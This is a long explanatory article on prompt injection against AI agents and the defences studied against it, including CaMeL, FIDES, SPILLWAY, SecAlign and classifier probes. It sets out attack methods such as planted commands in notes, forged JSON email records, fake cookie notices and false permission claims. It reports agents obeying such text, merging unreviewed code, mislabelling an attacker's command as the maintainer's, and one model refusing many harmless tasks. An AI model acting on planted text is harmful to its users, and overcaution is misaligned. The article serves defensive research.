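Attackers can also practise on a model beforehand. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half succeeded again. Suppose an attacker sends a message to 1,000 inboxes whose assistants all use the same model. At a success rate of 0.2%, two assistants would obey. If the attacker has already found a message that works on that model, and the inboxes are similar enough to the one used for practice, hundreds might.

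### How developers make models resist

Developers train models to treat instructions differently depending on their source. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's system prompt above the user's request, and both above text that tools return. They created training examples that taught the model to follow lower-ranked instructions when these were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to respond as if conflicting instructions were not there. A travel assistant trained this way should accept a user's request for a sea view, but ignore an instruction on a hotel page to book at any price.

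StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, combines formatting with training on attacked examples. The application uses reserved markers to separate the trusted instruction from outside data, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't simply forge one. The developers then train the model on many ordinary tasks and on some whose data contains a planted instruction. The target answer always does the original task, so the model learns to follow only instructions in the instruction part.

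SecAlign, by an overlapping group of researchers, also shows the model what a wrong answer looks like. Each attacked input x comes with a good answer y₊, which does the user's task, and a bad answer y₋, which carries out the planted instruction. Training adjusts the model to reduce the following quantity:

−log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to input x, and π₀ is the same probability before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The quantity falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. For example, if the Harbour Hotel's page contains an instruction to book a room there, the good answer compares hotels as the user asked, and the bad answer books the Harbour.

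Training a model on attacked examples makes it less likely to obey planted instructions, but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them. Meta entered a SecAlign model with 70 billion parameters, trained this way, in the competition. Dziemian and colleagues count it among the open-weight models, which anyone can download and which were generally less robust. They found that attacks succeeded notably less often against the Claude and GPT families. The training was evidently not enough to bring an older model up to their level.

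Filters are separate programs that scan incoming text before the model acts on it. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a filter that looks for injected instructions with an auditor that checks whether the agent's reasoning still serves the user's goal. According to VentureBeat, the two together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. VentureBeat points out that this result was not measured in a product that people use.

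Anthropic uses filters called probes to inspect each tool result and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Some of its products add a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and Anthropic calls the combination auto mode. If the probes and the classifier each missed one attack in 20, and their mistakes were independent, one attack in 400 would get past both. But they may tend to miss the same attacks. An attack worded as an ordinary request, like the EchoLeak email, could get past both if the requested action also looked ordinary. Both would also need to catch an email that contains no obvious command and merely claims that the user has already given permission.

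### Browser agents with and without safeguards

The greatest improvement from added safeguards appears in Anthropic's July test of browser agents. The test used 129 scenarios with ten attempts in each, and each attack was in a page or screenshot that the agent was certain to see. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time and worked at least once in 81 scenarios. With auto mode, one attempt out of 1,290 succeeded. For Opus 5, the rate without safeguards was 3.7%, and no attack succeeded with auto mode. (Both models were using "thinking", meaning that they wrote out their reasoning before acting.)

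Most of the protection for Opus 4.8 therefore came from the software around the model. Opus 5 itself was also much better at resisting the attacks. Anthropic always runs the probes in its Cowork product, so the configuration without safeguards exists only for testing. A developer who builds a browser agent directly on the model would not have the probes, so the higher rates, measured without safeguards, are the relevant ones.

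No successes in 1,290 attempts is a good result, but it doesn't prove the rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be about 0.2%. If all ten attempts in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test has in effect only 129 trials, and up to about 2% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable.

How the attacks were developed also matters. Anthropic called the July test adaptive. For a September version with 110 scenarios, Anthropic said that professional red-teamers had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and that the testers then applied them to later models. Fable 5.1 gave way in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The September test shows that the new models and safeguards resist attacks that worked on an older model, but it is weaker evidence of how they would fare against an attacker who practises on them.

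### When the attacker improves

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative over time, because developers can train on similar attacks while real attackers look for new ones. In 2025, adaptive attackers defeated most of the published defences that researchers tested, including some with reported attack success rates of zero.

Gray Swan's tool Shade imitates such an attacker. It improves its attacks by search and trial and error, with some human help. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade on new models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. In July, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards in 0.56% of attempts. By September, Gray Swan had trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in every scenario.

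| Stronger coding attacker, models with thinking | Attempts, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped about four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but the attacker still got through in every scenario. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive because the attacker trains on the scenarios it is tested on. Real attackers usually don't know how the target application works, and repeated attempts may expose them. This objection is fair for a company's private system but weaker for a popular coding assistant, because an attacker can get a copy and practise on it unobserved.

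Part of the September results comes from a safeguard against people misusing the model, which unexpectedly made it easier for strangers to misuse a user's agent. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving a cyberattack, it passes the request to Opus 4.8, which is easier to fool. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came from responses that Opus 4.8 gave. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success, although the classifier may have removed the most dangerous requests from that group. This makes little difference to the user, because the product as a whole still obeyed the attacker. Opus 5 also has this fallback, but some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

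The September card also corrects an error by Gray Swan, which had labelled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" when the models were thinking. In the computer-use test, the July rate for Opus 5 without thinking had been 0.39%. With thinking actually turned off, it was 3.57%, compared with 0.18% with thinking on. Thinking seems to have helped a great deal in that test, but the stronger coding attacker succeeded slightly more often when Opus 5 was thinking.

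### Whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with the July result of no successes in 129 browser scenarios. The gains in 2026 are considerable and probably matter most against the crude override commands common on the open web, but the evidence fits OpenAI's view better than the headline. The July card already reported successes in 4 of the 40 coding scenarios with probes switched on, and by September a better attacker had succeeded in all 40.

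The test results also give developers no fixed rate to plan around. The same model's rate rose from 0.56% to 90.93% in little more than a month, mainly because the attacker had improved. Developers have to assume that some planted instruction will eventually work, and decide what the agent should be able to do when that happens. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend designs that restrict an agent's abilities and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions, as CaMeL does.

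## CaMeL, a design that keeps outside text away from an agent's plan

CaMeL is built on the assumption that planted text will sometimes fool a language model, so it limits what the agent can do when that happens. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model, which never sees outside text, writes a short program from the user's request. Another model reads the outside text but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

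### Why language models have no parameterised query

A simpler solution would be a model that cannot mistake data for instructions, just as a database cannot when the programmer uses a parameterised query. David C (2025), technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why language models have no exact equivalent. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Labels and training can make it less likely to follow instructions in the data, but the underlying process still doesn't distinguish between the two.

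David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix that may never come. He prefers to compare it to a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program with greater privileges than their own into misusing them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends using ordinary software to restrict what they can do.

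CaMeL makes this separation outside the model. Its program resembles the fixed command in a parameterised query, and outside text only fills in the variables. The analogy is imperfect because a language model still has to read the outside text to find the right value, and that text can make it choose the wrong one.

### Willison's dual-model pattern

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed two years earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text without access to tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, sits between them and stores the untrusted text under variable names. For example, to summarise an email, the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model outputs an instruction to summarise $VAR1, the quarantined model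 writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to display $VAR2, without having received the text of the email or the summary.

Willison described this solution as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection.

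Debenedetti and colleagues found a further weakness. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it was new to him. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then carries out the right plan but sends the document to the attacker.

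### One request, with honest and dishonest notes

Take the request "send the report to the address in Bob's notes". CaMeL's privileged model, or planner, sees this sentence and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes   = read_file("Bob's notes")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes, type=Email)
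report  = read_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The planner finishes before the interpreter opens either file, so it has to write the last line without knowing the address.

If nobody has tampered with the notes, the interpreter reads them and passes them to the quarantined model, which returns Bob's address. The interpreter checks that the answer has the form of an email address and tags it as coming from the notes. It then reads the report, whose tag lists the people who may read it. Before sending anything, it checks the policy. Suppose the policy allows an email only if the recipient may read the attachment, and otherwise requires the user's approval. Bob is on the report's list, so the interpreter sends him the report.

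If someone has added a command to the notes telling any AI assistant to forward the user's whole mailbox to an outside address, an ordinary agent would read it in the same context as the user's request and might obey. In CaMeL, the planner never receives the command. The quarantined model does and may try to follow it, but it can only supply a value for the address, because it has no tool for opening the mailbox and the program contains no line that forwards the mailbox.

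If the quarantined model ignores the command, Bob gets the report as usual. If it returns the outsider's address, the interpreter finds at the last line that the recipient isn't on the report's list, and blocks the email or asks the user. Without a policy, the interpreter would send the report to the outsider, which is the weakness in the dual-model pattern.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, who include one of CaMeL's original authors, define the guarantee precisely. They call it control-flow integrity: the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. In the notation of Choi and colleagues, an ordinary agent chooses each step by computing LLM(I, D), where I is the instructions and D the data. CaMeL splits this in two:

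P = LLM(I), and then tool calls = P(D).

The planner writes the program P from I alone, and the interpreter runs P on D. Changing D can change the values P passes to its tools. If P contains a choice, such as "if the notes list two addresses, ask the user", D can also affect which branch P takes. But D cannot add a tool call that the planner did not write. If the developer has also set a policy, CaMeL is meant to ensure that every tool call complies with it.

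This holds however the attacker words the planted text. Gray Swan's automated attacker became far more successful against Claude Opus 5 after further training, but better wording cannot add a line to P.

The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which it isn't if someone has tricked the user into pasting in planted text. It also assumes that the interpreter tracks values correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter can miss an indirect influence. Suppose a program sets the recipient to Alice and changes it to Bob only if the notes mention Bob. If they don't, the recipient remains Alice and keeps its "trusted" tag, although the notes decided the outcome.

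CaMeL has a larger gap when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each of three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants from a database. The coordinating agent put the summary, which contained a planted command, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planner read the command and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output.

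### Information-flow control and FIDES

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a security method that dates from the 1970s. The system labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it, and passes those labels on to everything it derives from the data. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. A message that includes an untrusted address is also untrusted.

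*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that uses the same method but doesn't fix the whole plan in advance. Its planner chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can store it in a variable that the planner can't see. If the planner needs something from the text, a quarantined model can extract it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The planner can also read the text directly, but this makes its context untrusted, and the policy can then forbid consequential actions.

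FIDES therefore relies on its policies more heavily than CaMeL does. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Costa and colleagues found that practical attacks remained possible when policy checks were off, whereas outside text still could not have changed CaMeL's plan. The flexibility of FIDES helped with ordinary work. With policies on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

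### Tasks solved on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues released the AgentDojo benchmark in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a bank account, a Slack workspace and a travel service, and its current version combines 97 harmless user tasks with 35 attacker goals. AgentDojo measures how often an agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out an instruction planted in a tool's result.

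In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published results for a version that divides each set of tools among several agents. They protected each agent with CaMeL and set no policies. Dividing the tools made little difference by itself. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 solved 88.7% of the tasks with the original tools and 86.6% with the tools divided.

| Model | Tasks solved without CaMeL | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
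|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |

The attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another. Multi-CaMeL stopped them but reduced the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 solved to 66.0%. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps associating the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, Fable 5 solved 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

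CaMeL reduced task success less for newer models, presumably because they are better at writing programs for data they haven't seen. These models also had less to gain on this test. GPT-5.5's task success fell by 13 percentage points with CaMeL, although none of the attacks worked on it even without CaMeL. AgentDojo can therefore no longer show how much protection CaMeL adds to such a model. CaMeL could still protect it from real attackers, who can look for better attacks than AgentDojo's fixed templates.

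Other groups measured a larger drop in task completion. *Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL, with its policies enforced, cut the share of harmless tasks solved from 87.0% to 40.4%, while attack success fell from 28.3% to 0.4%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL solved 29 of the 97 tasks and withstood all 629 attacks. Both papers propose rival defences, so both groups had less reason to optimise CaMeL's performance.

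CaMeL's performance can depend heavily on its set-up. Its planner has to write code for tool results it has never seen, whereas an ordinary agent sees how a tool formats its results and adapts. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL performed reasonably. Policies can also lower CaMeL's score, because a blocked tool call may leave the user's task unfinished.

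CaMeL also takes longer. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), another paper with a competing system, reports an average of 26.6 seconds per run for CaMeL and 4.3 seconds for its own. And because CaMeL checks its policies as the program runs, a long task can fail at the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reduces this waste by checking the program before it starts. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it shows the path to the planner, which can rewrite the program.

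Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, the system keeps asking for approval and users learn to click yes without reading. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, was "deeply nervous" about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

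A fixed program can handle an unknown address by leaving a variable for it, and it can prepare for alternatives that the planner foresees. It has trouble when outside text determines which tasks need doing. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. Until someone reads the list, nobody knows whether the agent will need to send an email, book a room or pay a bill.

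In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks happened because the planner fixed the plan too early. Sometimes it became clear that another tool was needed only after an earlier one had returned its result. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the program continued anyway.

The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a cookie notice or an unexpected window can appear at any moment. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for such events in advance. The resulting plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. About half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. Even with these fallbacks, the strongest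 models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed, including CaMeL, could not handle tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. They counted FIDES among the exceptions, but Foerster and colleagues write that FIDES, like CaMeL, has fundamental difficulty when untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI to test defences on such tasks. They ran eight defences, not including CaMeL, on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Methods that only changed the prompt, such as marking or paraphrasing the outside text, added almost no time but gave little protection. Task Shield, which uses another model to check whether each action serves the user's goal, took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Progent,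 which restricts tool calls with written rules, was very good at stopping attacks meant to switch the agent to a different tool, but solved fewer than 30% of the ordinary tasks. It was also faster than the undefended agent, mainly because it refused so much.

None of the eight performed well when the attack changed an account number, a condition or a calculation but not the agent's choice of tool. Each resulting tool call looked legitimate because the user's task required that tool.

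AgentPI was a small test, and Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *ARGUS* that its makers had not released it. Weng's group built a larger test with 320 attacks. They also propose a different defense, called ARGUS, that lets outside text guide the agent but checks whether harmless evidence supports each action. If the user says "do what Alice asked in her email", a system that treats the email purely as data has no instructions it can follow. ARGUS would let the agent act on Alice's request and try to block an extra payment planted in the same email. It reduced attack success from 28.8% to 3.8% and completed 87.5% of tasks when there was no attack. That is a good result on hard tasks, but ARGUS lacks CaMeL's guarantee that planted text can't add an action.

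### False values that fit the plan

An attacker could also replace Bob's address in the notes with another, without writing any command. The quarantined model would read the notes correctly and return the false address. The interpreter can't distinguish this from the earlier attack, in which a command misled the quarantined model. The policy will catch the change if the new address isn't allowed to receive the report. But if Bob is an outside contractor whose real address isn't on the list either, the system will ask the user for the same approval whether the address is real or false. The user can tell which it is only if they already know Bob's address, and then there was little need to look it up.

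Willison quotes CaMeL's creators as saying that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved." Foerster and colleagues, including two of those creators, write that separating the planner from the reader "does not prevent data-flow attacks", in which malicious content affects the values passed to tools or the conditions that select a branch. Policies can stop some of these attacks, but only where a rule can distinguish a good call from a bad one. An attacker who can forge the metadata behind a tag, such as the sender of a message, may still get past such a rule.

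Rules are especially hard to write for an agent that works with a mouse, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent's plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's website without departing from its plan.

A false price can do the same to the travel assistant. If the user asks for the cheapest quiet hotel near the harbour, the planner may write a program that collects the prices, picks the lowest and books that hotel. The owner of the Harbour Hotel only has to advertise a price below the Garden's and charge more on arrival. A spending limit won't help, since the false price is low. A policy could compare the advertised price with an independent booking service's quote before payment. The false report about the Garden's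 locked exits is harder to catch, because none of the assistant's tools can inspect the building.

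## Forged records that an agent takes for trusted data

A rule that depends on who sent a message works only if the system identifies the sender correctly. An email service gets the sender's name from its own records, but an agent usually gives the model the name and the message as one piece of text. In agent data injection, an attacker writes text that the model mistakes for part of the system's own records, such as a sender's name, a comment's author or a tool's result. The text doesn't have to contain any commands. Choi and colleagues described the attack in July 2026 and found that it worked about half the time on an agent that ignored nearly all the planted commands in the same benchmark.

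### Trusted and untrusted data in one email

Choi and colleagues split the agent's data D into trusted data, D_T, which the tool or the agent generates, and untrusted data, D_U. In an email, D_T includes the sender's address, the message's ID number and the field names ("sender", "subject", "body"). The subject line and the body belong to D_U, because whoever wrote the email could put anything there. "Trusted" means only that the value comes from the system. If a fraudster sends an email from their own address, that address is still trusted data, because it correctly shows where the email came from.

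With A again for the attacker's text, the earlier condition for instruction injection becomes

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ A, (D_T, D_U)),

and agent data injection succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ A, D_U)).

The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker can write only into the untrusted data. The right-hand sides show that the model mistakes A for part of the instructions in instruction injection, and for part of the trusted data in agent data injection. A planted fact, such as the false fire report, can work without either mistake as long as the model accepts it as true.

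Suppose a user asks the travel assistant to book the hotel that a colleague, Alice, chose in her email. A stranger has also sent the user an email. Partway through the body, the stranger has inserted text that imitates the end of that email and the start of a new one from Alice, saying she chose the Harbour Hotel. The model treats this one email as two, one of them from Alice, and books the Harbour. If the stranger had simply written that Alice chose the Harbour, the model could have recognized that the claim came from someone else.

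### Why the model sees a second email

Agents often receive emails in JSON, a data format that uses punctuation to mark where each field and record begins and ends. An ordinary program reads JSON with a parser, which follows exact rules. If the body of an email contains the same punctuation, the email tool escapes it by adding a mark that makes the parser treat it as plain text. The parser therefore always finds one email, whatever the sender writes.

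A language model has no such parser. It infers what each part of the text probably is from the wording and layout, so a good enough imitation can pass for a new record. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on several kinds of imitation with escaped or incorrect punctuation, which a parser would not have accepted as a boundary. On JSON data, each kind succeeded in 35.8% to 43.3% of cases. The overall shape mattered more than the exact characters. Across six models, complete fake records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, while fragments that did not form a valid record succeeded 11.8% to 20.0% of the time.

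Models also seem to rely on the style of a text to identify its source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of several models. They placed the same passages under different labels, such as "user" or "tool", so that the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For passages of the model's own reasoning, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that they were such reasoning. The average was 83% without any labels and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, so style apparently mattered more than the labels.

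In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where this kind of confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The probes distinguish between speakers, and nobody has shown that models tell the fields of an email apart in the same way. If they do, that would explain why a model accepts a forged email whose punctuation is wrong.

### Results for six models

Choi and colleagues used 112 test cases with JSON data, such as calendar events, emails and comments on program code, and 45 with web page data. The questions were simple, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data.

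| Model | Attack success on JSON data | Attack success on web page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted planted text best in the Gray Swan competition, but it accepted the forged data in about a third of cases. For some models, the attack succeeds more often on web pages, partly because browser agents do not escape punctuation, so an attacker can copy the real boundaries exactly. When the copies were inexact, the success rate against GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to between 20.0% and 53.3%. The web page test set is small, so modest differences between models mean little.

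### Products that acted on forged records

The attack also worked on three browser agents that people use (Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser). The user asked only for a summary of product reviews, but a planted review made the agents click a button that the attacker had chosen, which could place an order.

Three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, mistook a stranger's comment for a project maintainer's and ran the command it recommended. They also accepted a forged tool result as proof that they had already reviewed a code change and merged the change without reading the real code. When connected to email, ChatGPT and Claude misidentified the sender of a message.

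Asking the user for approval gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but did not say which button it would click. The coding agents asked before running a command, but Claude Code described the attacker's software in its request as the maintainer's suggestion. A careful user might well have approved it, since the user had asked for the maintainer's fix.

Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to the vendors before submitting their paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not yet responded. In *Agent Data Injection*, a post from July 2026, Choi wrote that the fake review still worked on Claude in Chrome with the latest models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The attack failed against OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each button an identifier that an attacker can't easily predict.

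### Defences that look for commands

Choi and colleagues tested defences by adding 108 data injection attacks to the AgentDojo benchmark and comparing them with its 935 instruction injection attacks. Every agent used GPT-5.2. Instruction injection succeeded 0.2% of the time without an added defence, and between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time with one. The table gives the results for data injection.

| Defence added to GPT-5.2 | What it does | Data injection success |
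|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions serve the user's goal | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then gives the steps to separate agents | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Keeps outside text away from the planner | 25.0% |
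| CaMeL, normal policies | Also checks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with written rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict policies | Also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks but none of the forged records. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 data injection attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It correctly identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those 14, so its explanations for the rest could have misled the person reviewing them. The agent was still doing the user's task during the data injection attacks, so neither the incoming text nor the agent's goal looked wrong.

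These numbers probably overstate the gap between the two attacks. Developers have had time to train against attacks like AgentDojo's fixed templates, while the forged records were new. Stronger attackers such as Gray Swan's Shade can still make recent models obey injected commands, and training on forged records might help models detect them. But training a model to ignore commands in outside text evidently doesn't teach it which parts of that text the system supplied.

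With strict policies, CaMeL stopped every attack but solved only 36.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the agent without added defences. With normal policies, it let many attacks through because of a bug. Values lost the tag marking them as untrusted when CaMeL's quarantined model extracted them from a tool's result. The researchers reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

### Making boundaries harder to imitate

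Deleting anything in untrusted fields that could imitate the boundary reduced attack success to at most 3.0% on JSON data and 26.7% on web page data. But this also removed punctuation that web addresses and file paths need, so the models answered fewer ordinary questions correctly. On JSON data, their accuracy fell from at least 81.2% to between 67.9% and 72.3%.

Unpredictable codes interfere less with the agent's ordinary work. The application adds a fresh code to each field name and tells the model to trust only fields that carry it. In tests of single models, this cut attack success on JSON data to between 0.0% and 3.0%. The full agent still solved 83.3% of its ordinary tasks, but 28.7% of the attacks succeeded. Most of the successful attacks used fake items in lists. For example, the agent included a forged payment in a total even though the code was missing. The method also needs named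 fields, so it can't protect running text.

*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four special markers, which an attacker can't simply type, to show where the trusted instruction and the outside data begin and end. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and Zhao and colleagues trained only the markers' embeddings. An attacker can imitate a marker's appearance, but the imitation doesn't automatically acquire the marker's learned role. Such imitations raised attack success from 0.00% to 0.48% on one of four models and made no difference on the other three.

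These are good results, although the models were small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and the markers were trained on the same five kinds of imitation used in the tests. The markers also separate only instructions from data, so in the travel example, Alice's real emails and the stranger's forgery would all lie between the same pair of data markers. To protect the sender's name, an application would need separate markers around each trusted field, which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

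### Keeping trusted fields out of the text

All these methods still rely on the model to identify where the trusted data ends. It is safer for ordinary software to read the trusted fields before they become part of the text. The email service supplies the sender's address as a separate value, which nothing in the body can change. For the hotel booking, a program could give the model only the emails whose sender field contains Alice's address. This would exclude the stranger's email, however convincing the forgery. A coding agent could select a maintainer's comments in the same way.

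Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, apply this idea to the places where an agent sends messages, files or money. Their software collects addresses and account names from the fields in which tools return them, before the results become text for the model. When the agent proposes an action, the software looks up the recipient. If the recipient appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request, the software allows the action only if the recipient came from one of these fields and doesn't also appear in free text, such as the body of an email. An agent can therefore reply to the person who sent an email, but the software rejects an address that someone wrote in the body. Imitating trusted data more closely doesn't help the attacker, because the lookup doesn't rely on a model to judge the text.

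The lookup also blocks some legitimate requests, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. Fixed rules allow some of these, and a separate model can reconsider others. That model cannot approve a recipient found in text that SPILLWAY has removed as a suspected instruction. These exceptions make the system more useful, but they could also let an attacker's address through.

With SPILLWAY in place, AgentDojo's standard planted instruction never redirected an action to the attacker's target in tests of three fairly small models. An automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, but Lim and colleagues replayed its attacks without letting it adapt to SPILLWAY. Both kinds of attack planted instructions, so the results don't show how many of the forged records in Choi's tests SPILLWAY would stop.

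Its guarantee also covers only where an action goes. If a forged email from Alice changes a summary, or the text of a message to the right person, the recipient check won't detect it. Lim and colleagues also assume that tools don't put values chosen by an attacker into the trusted fields. If a website lets users type any name into an "author" field, software that reads the field directly will get any false name they enter.

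## Emails that falsely claim the user's permission

Even an assistant that always knows who sent an email must decide whether to believe what the sender says. Suppose a colleague writes that the department head has approved a travel refund. The email contains no instruction and doesn't imitate a system record, and if the claim is true, the assistant may be right to act on it. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) test how email assistants handle such claims and argue that no fixed policy can stop every false claim without also blocking some honest requests.

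### Two emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to write 4,200 pairs of business emails. In one pair, Lina Davis from finance reminds Alex that an expense report is due today. In the neutral version, Lina invites Alex to have the assistant send the confirmation. In the other, she claims that a standing finance procedure already allows the assistant to send it. The emails are otherwise identical, and neither contains the override commands that filters usually look for.

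The right response depends on what Alex asked for. If Alex asked only for a summary of pending finance emails, the assistant should send nothing, whichever version it reads. If Alex told it to handle expense follow-ups and send confirmations, it should reply to either version.

Two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could barely distinguish the versions with the false claim from those without it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a filter gives a higher score to a random email with the false claim than to a random email without it. A perfect filter would reach 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard reached 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and Prompt Guard 2 reached 0.59. This is not surprising, since Meta trained the filters to recognise injected commands. The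 filters also received only the email, so they couldn't compare the claim with Alex's request.

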